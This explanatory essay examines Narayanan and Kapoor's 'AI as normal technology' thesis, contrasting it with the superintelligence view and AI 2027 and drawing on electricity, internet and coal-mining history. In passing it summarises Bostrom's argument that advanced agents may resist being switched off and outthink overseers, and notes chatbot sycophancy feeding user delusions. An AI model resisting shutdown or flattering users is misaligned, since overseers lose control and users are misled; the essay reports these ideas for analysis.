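# What "normal" means in the claim that AI is a normal technology

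## Who says that AI is normal technology, and what are they arguing against?

"AI as normal technology" is a view of how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. They group AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades as people bought products and slowly changed their habits, firms and laws. They argue against the view that AI may soon become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, which people could not control by ordinary means.

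Narayanan and Kapoor came to the subject as critics of the AI industry's sales claims. Narayanan had led a project on how companies collect personal information, and his work was among the first to show that machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes. Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, had worked on AI at Facebook. Much of their book *AI Snake Oil*, published in September 2024, concerns older predictive software that vendors sold to employers, universities, and courts deciding whom to imprison. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, thinks readers must read four of the pair's works together to see their full argument. Much of the essay concerns a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, which may surprise readers who know only the book and expect the essay to debunk AI again.

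The essay is more than 15,000 words long and has four parts. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan turned the parts into questions: how soon the transformative effects will come, what role labour will have, how prepared people are for catastrophic risks, and what policymakers should do.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. It distinguishes between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and says that each moves at its own pace. A better method changes little until someone has turned it into a useful product and many people and organisations have changed how they work.

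The second part of the essay describes a division of labour in which people and organisations keep control of advanced AI, and controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's work. To make this case, the essay divides intelligence into capability and power, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) in *Artificial Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* Roughly, capability is what a system can do and power is what it is in a position to bring about. A system can gain a great deal of capability without anyone giving it power.

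The third part covers the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor give the companies that develop and deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with safety regulation where market incentives fall short. In the part on policy, they recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can foresee or fully prevent. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because its downsides would then resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality.

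In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor use the claim that AI is normal technology to describe today's systems, to predict what AI will be like for the foreseeable future, and to recommend how people should treat it. They argue that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

### The superintelligence worldview

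The opposing view has a longer history and influential supporters. In their first footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a 2012 paper on the motivation of advanced artificial agents and the book *Superintelligence*. They also cite a 2023 statement on governing superintelligence by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

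The reasoning starts from the fact that AI systems are becoming more capable, including at AI research. If they come to do all of that research, each generation of systems could design a better successor faster than human researchers could, so progress would accelerate. This is recursive self-improvement, and people who expect it to happen quickly speak of an intelligence explosion. It could lead to systems that outperform the best humans at almost everything. Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If such an agent could also outthink its overseers, the usual safeguards might fail. People who hold this view therefore emphasize solving alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act in accordance with human values, before the most capable systems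 arrive. In a more hopeful version, superintelligence brings health and abundance. Narayanan and Kapoor object that both versions treat AI as something like "a separate species".

The best-known statement of the view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. It appeared two weeks before the essay, which made the essay look like a rebuttal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the timing was a coincidence, because a Knight Institute symposium on AI and democratic freedoms had set their publication date. Journalists still paired the two works. Wladawsky-Berger notes that the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* had Kokotajlo as its guest one week and Narayanan soon after. A June 2025 article in Prospect contrasted the essay with "AI prophets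 like Kokotajlo" and called it the "much less hyped" of the two.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article the two teams later wrote together for Asterisk, is the fairest source on what divides them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and mention superintelligence, nanofactories and Dyson swarms (vast arrays of collectors around a star) as possibilities. They expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate sharply around the time that AI systems automate AI research. They do not insist on the year in their title. They forecast the arrival of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which they mean AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. When *AI 2027* came out, their median dates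 for this were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two. By the time of the joint article, they had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

When a machine takes over one task, people usually move to another, and the tasks that remain limit how fast the whole process can go. Both camps think this historical pattern will hold for AI short of strong AGI, including AI that automates parts of AI research. Strong AGI would break the pattern because it would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that things would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, but they doubt this will happen. They think nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging today's models, because building it will require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace.

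The camps also disagree about how to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps, but they expect much of the control to come from other methods. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree about weaker systems but expect those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

### The terms of the argument

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that leads to many further inventions. Electricity, the standard example, was first used to light streets and later to run motors, refrigerators and computers. Thompson, a journalist who has written about the essay, groups AI as the essay describes it with electricity, the car and the internet. Treating AI as a general-purpose technology lets Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the history of earlier ones, whose adoption was slow and uncertain.

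Technological determinism is the idea that a technology's own properties fix its effects on society. A determinist would infer AI's social consequences directly from what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this idea, and especially the notion that AI is itself an agent that determines its future. Their examples in the guide are cars and social media, whose effects on society came from complicated interactions between people and machines that nobody could have predicted from the engineering.

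Capability, deployment and diffusion are three more terms that help separate an invention from its consequences. A capability is something an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Deployment makes the capability available to users in a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through an economy, along with the changes in habits, firms and rules that this use requires. Narayanan illustrates the process with programming. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, supply the capability, and an AI code editor offers it to users as a product. People who make simple apps with AI are early adopters. His example of the last stage, adaptation, is "extreme personalization". He takes the scheme from diffusion-of-innovations theory, an established body of research on how new practices spread.

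People who say that AI is spreading at record speed often mean that it has been quick to deploy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, although access was wide. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, switches between models automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that it dramatically increased the use of thinking models. That fits their emphasis on products, but it also means that low use may reflect an awkward menu for choosing models, which is quick to fix, as much as people's slowness to change their habits.

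### A worldview, and a missing article

In a note to readers of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have the unusual goal of setting out a worldview rather than defending a single proposition. They took this approach partly because the literature on superintelligence is so large that a point-by-point reply would have made the essay several times longer. They call the essay a first statement of their views, with more to follow.

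Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason for setting out a whole alternative is that they think the parts of a worldview support one another. Those parts are assumptions, a vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, tools for finding things out, predictions and possibly values. Two people with different worldviews can look at the same chart of ChatGPT's growth and each become more confident in their own view. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the superintelligence worldview has become so dominant in discussions of AI that a person steeped in it may not notice that a coherent alternative exists. Replying to any single argument would leave that person's other assumptions unchanged.

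The guide gives two examples of the trouble this causes. The *AI 2027* group often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much as it does in 2025. The group then asks about 2035 or 2045 and counts the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within the rival worldview.

The other example concerns the essay's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Scott Alexander objected that evolution put no particular pressure on humans to become perfect forecasters, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this irrelevant because by human ability they mean what people can do with their training and tools, including AI, not what biology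 alone gives them.

They have a fair complaint about Alexander's reply. Still, someone could test the disputed claim by running a contest between a forecasting system and a trained team and keeping score. The claims that make up a worldview are still open to argument, and critics have continued to dispute them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens concedes that *AI as Normal Technology* makes good points about benchmarks, reliability and slow diffusion, but objects that it uses them to play down AI's impact.

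The title has caused a smaller confusion. It reads "as normal technology", without "a", and Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide that they left out the "a" on purpose. Their claim covers everything that people call AI, and similar technologies that go by other names, rather than one kind of AI such as large language models. "A normal technology" would suggest that they were sorting individual technologies into normal and abnormal ones, which they say they are not doing. They mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. Few readers have kept to the wording. Wladawsky-Berger adds the "a" when he gives the title, *The Economist* asked in a headline whether AI was "just a 'normal' technology", and the first point of agreement in the joint article, which Narayanan and Kapoor signed, is that before strong AGI, AI "will be a normal technology".

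### From the essay to the book

The pair announced on the day the essay appeared that they would expand it into their next book. Their newsletter's archive lists two follow-ups, *AGI is not a milestone* on 1 May 2025 and *Could AI slow science?* on 16 July. In the guide, published on 9 September, they corrected misreadings, restated the thesis as a claim about the long causal chain between AI capabilities and their effects on society, and renamed the newsletter, previously *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay.

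The joint article with the *AI 2027* authors dates from November 2025. It grew out of a workshop that July at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, where Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none, and Carlini wrote the first draft of a list of agreements instead.

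Narayanan and Kapoor continued to explain the idea in interviews and talks in 2026. Kapoor discussed the essay with Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law on Future Knowledge, a podcast made by Authors Alliance and the Internet Archive, in an episode released on 25 February. In July Narayanan gave a keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?* at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Other essays that year applied the framework to legal services, software engineering and the question of whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention.

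Narayanan and Kapoor have not yet published the book. In September 2025 they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. A year later, in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they still described the original essay as the one "we are expanding into our next book". They gave no title or new date, so the plan seems to stand. The phrase continues to draw opposition, including from people who do not expect a superintelligence. On 23 November 2026 Audrey Watters, a long-standing critic of educational technology, gave a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* to a California State University series on AI in education.

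## What does "normal" say about AI and society?

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe how AI and society affect each other. The word doesn't describe the inner nature of AI systems, so it leaves open whether a chatbot understands anything and how capable its successors will be. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. But they claim that even a very capable system reaches people through products, workplaces and laws, which strongly influence what it changes and how fast.

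*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contains the most compact restatement of the thesis, in one paragraph. The paragraph begins with the long causal chain from a gain in AI capability to an effect on society, and ends with the limits on what AI systems can bring about.

### From capability to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI helps or harms people when someone uses it, not when a laboratory develops it. One of their examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use to a doctor who has yet to spot the illness, and the test scores did not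 reveal this problem.

Deployment comes partway along the causal chain. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in 2025 that the chain has four stages and that the last, adaptation, takes the most time. In his World Bank slides, he describes how to measure each stage and what slows it down.

| Stage | What happens | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers improve AI methods | Benchmarks, which are standard tests | Herding around popular ideas |
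| Product development | Companies turn methods into applications | Trials of whether a tool helps professionals | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work before a product is usable |
| Early adoption | Individuals find uses and learn the risks | Surveys of use | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Firms, industries and laws change | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

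The stages also feed back into one another. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because its games put no one at risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better driving allowed more realistic trips, and those trips produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because companies could not put many more cars on the road at each round without endangering people.

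Each step in the chain gives somebody a chance to intervene. When a doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, for example, malpractice law, the profession's code of conduct and medical device regulation all affect what the doctor does with the answer, and none of them requires any change to the model. Because of these chances to intervene, Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how fast capabilities develop and would put more effort into deployment.

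However, a chance to intervene helps only if people use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. They also list the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, among the shocks that society should prepare for. A thief can deploy the model without asking the developer, which removes one of the chances to intervene.

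In the last part of the restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They expect this to hold even under recursive self-improvement.

Some of these limits come from the way the world works. Researchers have to try a new drug on patients, and much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, where no model can read it. Other limits are rules people make. Computer security specialists, for instance, follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access that its task requires. The argument is much stronger for drug trials than for access rules. A better model does not make a patient's body respond sooner, but a company may well decide to give it more access. Access rules limit AI only while people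 follow them, which is presumably why Narayanan and Kapoor added "and should be".

### Electricity and its institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* uses electricity as its main precedent and concentrates on factories. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. At that time, a single steam engine or water wheel powered a whole factory. It turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts and belts ran from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole plant.

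Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor driving 1,200 looms this way. Larger gains came when owners gave small groups of machines, and later each machine, a motor of their own. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. This required new buildings, new ways of organising work, and new hiring and training.

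American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that these motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive in 1899 and about half some twenty years later. By 1929 the share was about 78%. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation for the delay: owners could not profitably replace older plants that still worked. According to Devine's figures, output per hour of labour in manufacturing rose by 72% between 1919 and 1929, after rising by only 12% in the previous decade. The timing is consistent with electrification raising productivity, though other things also changed in those years.

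Part of the delay was technical. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and for years afterwards steam remained cheaper in plants that needed a lot of power. But large motors were running textile mills by the mid-1890s, and factories took another quarter of a century to get half the power for their machinery from electricity. Only this later part of the delay supports the normal technology thesis.

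The rest of electricity's history fits the thesis at least as well, because it shows institutions acting on each part of the chain. Faulty wiring started fires, and insurers, who paid for the damage, wanted to prevent them. In 1894 William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for the insurance industry, founded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical products and certified those that met its standards. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and cities and states later wrote it into law. These measures governed how people installed and used electricity but left inventors free to build better generators.

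In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electric companies' prices and service, and most other states did the same within a decade or so. A company typically got a territory without competitors and in return accepted controlled prices and a duty to serve everyone there. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, had asked for such a bargain as early as 1898. The commissions could not easily control holding companies that owned utilities in many states, so Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the largest of them.

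By that year only about a tenth of American farms had electricity. The share was 47.5% in Washington State but 5.5% in Montana, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, although the technology was the same in both. Lines to scattered farms cost more per customer, and many utilities did not want to build them. In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to build the lines, often to cooperatives that farmers had formed.

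The Minnesota Historical Society, in *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*, describes one of these cooperatives in Douglas County. Farmers paid $2.50 a share to join. In July 1936 the cooperative borrowed $50,000 at 2% interest to build 56 miles of line, and in September 1937 the first 45 farms got power. Nationally, almost 97% of farms had electricity by 1960, according to the history project Living New Deal in *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. Reaching that share took 78 years from Edison's first sales and required public credit.

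The history of electricity gives reason for optimism about what institutions can do, but less about how soon they will do it. The national code came fifteen years after Edison's first station, and the state commissions of 1907 came twenty-five years after it. That pace was tolerable partly because electricity could do no good or harm in a building until somebody ran a wire to it. In an earlier version of his argument (1989), David warned that the parallel between electrical and information technology would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

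### The internet

The internet is a closer comparison because it delivers software. Narayanan and Kapoor recall from their own experience in the 1990s that its gradual deployment gave people time to adapt. Personal computers were too expensive at first, so people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. By the time they could afford a computer and a slow dial-up connection, they had some practice, and they learned more as connections got faster and websites multiplied.

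AI has removed that buffer, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. A new capability now reaches users almost at once, and they have to keep deciding whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion feel dramatically faster but speeds it up only slightly, because people still need time to change their habits, and organisations need longer. This reply is reasonable for benefits, which require people to reorganise their work, but weaker for harms that require no reorganisation, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely user. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise.

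Law helped the internet spread. In the United States, the ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, so people could trust a contract they had signed online. Narayanan notes in his slides that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning. Yet the effect on productivity was small. The internet devastated some professions and helped the great majority, and all of this took a few decades. He expects generative AI to follow the same course.

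### Software engineering

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in their newsletter in June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor examined AI's effect on software engineering. They chose this occupation because AI is most capable there, adoption has been exceptionally rapid and few regulations restrict its use. The computer scientist Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 developers for *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* and found that most had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. If capability and adoption were enough to eliminate jobs, software engineering jobs should be among the first to go.

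Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineers' work into three layers, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, which includes working out what users need and specifying it exactly. They execute by designing and writing the code. They deliver by testing the result, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. AI has compressed the execute layer but left deciding and delivering largely unchanged, and both depend on a deep understanding of the code and the business.

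Writing code was a modest part of the job even before AI. Wladawsky-Berger cites a 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft, who spent 15% of a typical day on code, 14% on debugging, 15% in meetings and 10% on email. A newer paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, covers 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code these developers produced, but only a 30% increase in releases of finished software. The contrast probably exaggerates how much the remaining human work limits releases, because an agent can write ten lines where one would do, but a 30% increase is still small for a tool that writes most of the code.

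Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even a perfect coding machine would change less than people expect. As AI takes over simpler decisions, those decisions stop giving a company any advantage over its competitors, and people apply their judgement to harder ones. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on jobs starts with layoffs that companies or the press had attributed to AI. Jack Dorsey cited AI when his payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor had demanded savings. When the software company Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, its chief executive said none of them had to do with AI. They also cite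 a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than money trouble.

Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a box for technological innovation or automation. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had ticked it, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Narayanan and Kapoor caution that companies may under-report automation because ticking the box could carry risks.

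Layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves. Employers who need fewer people usually stop replacing those who leave, which costs less than firing anyone. The best evidence Narayanan and Kapoor cite on hiring supports their view less well. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing after ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Three years at that rate would leave roughly 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. They reply that the study misses self-employment, so some of the absent employees may have started businesses. That is possible, but they don't show how many did. The finding refutes predictions of sudden mass unemployment among programmers, but it also suggests that the profession already has fewer jobs than it would without AI.

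Some of the layoff evidence can also be read another way. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 2% had made large staff cuts because of AI they had put to use, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think these executives acted on a false story. But the workers still lost their jobs, and a count of AI's effect on employment should include them.

One reader objected in the comments that demand for junior engineers was falling dramatically. Juniors learn the trade by executing, the reader argued, so within five years there will be too few senior people to decide and deliver. The reader gave no data but identified a real weakness in the model. If deciding and delivering require deep understanding, and engineers have gained that understanding by writing code, then automating execution could eventually cause a shortage of people able to do the other two.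 Narayanan and Kapoor left the question of who gains and who loses, including by seniority, to a later essay.

The model also relies on AI's present faults more than they admit. They say that capability is not what has kept AI out of the outer layers, yet they argue that engineers must check what they deliver partly because "today's AI is so unreliable". Better models could remove that reason. In that case, they say, people can still choose, through norms, law and policy, to hold humans accountable. The outer layer would then be a limit because people want it to be, like the access rules that a company could relax.

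Narayanan and Kapoor are most tentative about demand. They expect people to want much more software as it gets cheaper, and they think this might even increase the number of engineers, as it has since 1950. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives some reason for doubt, because it found that people did not use the resulting mobile apps any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, whereas businesses still have many processes to turn into software.

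### A class of technologies, or a way to treat one

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are only asking people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They regard this as a very weak claim, one that many readers find almost tautological. They say they are not sorting technologies, though all these comparisons make it sound as if AI belongs to a class called "normal technologies" with electricity and the internet.

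"AI belongs to this class" is a claim about what AI has in common with electricity, and evidence could show it to be false. "Treat AI as we treat this class" is advice. People can accept either one without the other. The Substack writer oliviahelens thinks the essay's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is not normal. Someone else might agree that AI resembles the car but reject the advice because governments waited far too long to make cars safe.

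Narayanan and Kapoor support their advice with an assumption, stated near the end of the essay, that AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns of diffusion to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is weaker than saying that AI belongs to a fixed class, because evidence can overturn it, but it is more than a recommendation. oliviahelens disputes it, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not be continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because a slow start is compatible with an abrupt change later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need their argument that external limits will continue to hold as AI improves.

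The advice is also indefinite, because people have treated past general-purpose technologies differently. American governments controlled electric companies' prices, required them to serve the public and lent money for rural lines. They never regulated internet prices in a comparable way, and the ESIGN Act removed a legal obstacle to using the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to regulate AI according to its use, sector by sector, but someone else could cite electricity to argue for a public commission that sets AI companies' prices.

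## Does "normal" mean minor or harmless?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that calling AI "normal" means it will change little or do little damage, although both readings have some basis in what they wrote. Readers arrive at them by taking "normal" to mean that something needs no attention, as it often does in everyday speech. A doctor who calls a test result normal, for example, is telling the patient not to worry.

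### How large the effects could be

An article in the business publication Quartz comes close to the first reading. The writer uses the thesis to support researchers who think AI may be "genuinely important but ultimately ordinary", but also says that normal doesn't mean insignificant. The precedents given are the printing press, electricity and the internet, though electricity seems ordinary only to people who grew up with it.

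Narayanan and Kapoor write in the second sentence of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". In the same sentence, they count electricity and the internet as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare themselves to someone looking ahead at the start of the first Industrial Revolution. That person could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like and how to prepare for it, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They use the comparison to explain why they describe a world with far more advanced AI but don't guess what comes after it. The comparison also indicates the scale of change they expect.

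*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that its expectations about work seem to be "at the more aggressive end" of the range among economists who study the subject. It gives no figures and names no economists, so readers can't check the ranking. But the essay forecasts a large change in what people do all day, since controlling AI would take up more and more of their work. It even allows that AI might one day automate every task people do now, though it denies that this would make human labour superfluous. Because the essay expects the content of jobs to change much more than their number, anyone who measures AI's impact by unemployment will miss the large change it forecasts.

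Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that they are AI sceptics. They write that their view could count as sceptical only in "the Silicon Valley bubble". They suggest that people seeking a middle position between the essay and *AI 2027* may find that the essay is already one. They agree with AI's promoters that AI will not become a niche technology that most people can ignore, like cryptocurrency.

The "minor" reading is more accurate about the near future. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%. He thinks the thesis fits much of this evidence.

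Some of the benefits may also never arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made faster, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. In legal services and scientific research, they think competition can cancel out the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither gains anything. They also point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising. The hopeful part of their forecast therefore depends on reforms that institutions may not make.

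### Four kinds of risk

Thompson knows that normal technologies can do harm, but he sometimes uses "normal" as if it meant harmless. For example, he contrasts a plan to treat AI as normal and let the chipmaker Nvidia export powerful chips to China with a plan to treat it as abnormal and have the government stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote the passage in their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that criminals and other attackers could misuse AI, and write, "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk because many of their computer systems are poorly defended.

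The original essay already analysed four kinds of risk: accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. For each, Narayanan and Kapoor argue about which protections will work, without claiming that people need none.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI accidents to those of nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race to build power stations. Accidents at power stations harmed people nearby, and the backlash severely limited the industry in many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect a race between countries to cause AI accidents.

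"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race as competitors deploying AI with too little oversight because each fears losing to a less careful rival. It says such races may occur in particular industries and calls for regulation specific to each industry to deal with them. It says talk of a race between the United States and China has been about developing models, and it reports no sign of a matching rush to adopt AI carelessly. The essay leaves out military AI, though it agrees that this is a concern. This is a large omission for anyone using the essay to judge how dangerous AI is, because armed forces have some of the strongest reasons to deploy a system before it is ready.

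Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic about misuse than the word "normal" suggests. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they consider this protection extremely brittle and unlikely to improve enough. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the defence to be where attacks arrive, such as in email systems that filter out scams.

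The slow spread of technology makes Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast reassuring, but it does not protect against attackers. As they say in their reply to Thompson, an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. Their example is the early internet, when worms (programs that spread by themselves through networks) caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and paying people to report flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might give attackers the advantage again. They apply the same reasoning to biological attacks. An attacker who gets information from AI still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and they say society can already intervene at those steps, for example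 by screening synthetic biology orders more carefully.

They worry most about less sudden harms. If AI is normal technology, they argue, the risks that matter most include inequality, worse working conditions, large job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. These harms come from people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests. Their precedent is again the Industrial Revolution, which brought overcrowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation. They think such risks are extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan likewise advised people to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence.

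The "harmless" reading fits much of what people currently do with AI, even in dangerous fields. The guide discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the figure includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor think even this use is sensible, because an unreliable system can still help a doctor catch mistakes.

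### The human cost of normal technologies

Thompson's article lists things that are historically normal for a new technology. It may create a financial bubble, a market in which one company takes almost everything, or a monopoly that the government has to restrain, as happened with railroads, Standard Oil and AT&T. It may destroy some jobs and create others, as the internal combustion engine did on farms. There may be a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. Attackers and defenders may compete to exploit it, as lockpickers and locksmiths do, until they reach a new balance.

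Most items on this list end well. Lost jobs lead to long-run growth, chaos leads to order, and the contest between attack and defence stops short of destroying the world. But the list doesn't show how long each outcome took or how many people suffered in the meantime.

Safety law in American coal mining took most of a century to develop. On 6 December 1907, an explosion in a mine at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 men and boys by the official count. According to federal records, 3,242 of about 680,000 American coal miners died in the mines that year, or roughly one in 210. Several states already had mine inspectors. Congress created a federal Bureau of Mines in 1910 but did not let its inspectors enter mines until 1941. It passed a law with fines for every safety violation only in 1969, a year after another explosion in West Virginia killed 78 miners. Accidents killed more than 100,000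 American coal miners over the 20th century, not counting deaths from black lung, a disease caused by coal dust.

Coal mining was an industry rather than a general-purpose technology, but it fueled two of them, steam engines and, through many power stations, electrification. The 1969 law came 62 years after Monongah. If AI follows a similar course, its history will be normal in their sense, and many people will have suffered harm that earlier regulation could have prevented.

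### Harms that nobody predicted

A normal technology can also surprise people. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been more explicit about this, and that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along". The possibility of surprise follows from their rejection of technological determinism.

Their first example of a surprise is AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Another is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It has contributed to what the press calls "AI psychosis", in which a person develops delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed chatbots, addiction and mental health in *AI Snake Oil*, by analogy with social media. But they say anticipating that chatbots could affect mental health is much easier than predicting which problems will appear and how to avoid them.

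Many people predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this had not happened. This is evidence that the forecasters were wrong about the timing and too confident. It is weaker evidence that such manipulation will never matter, because slow adoption could delay an organised campaign just as it delays AI's benefits.

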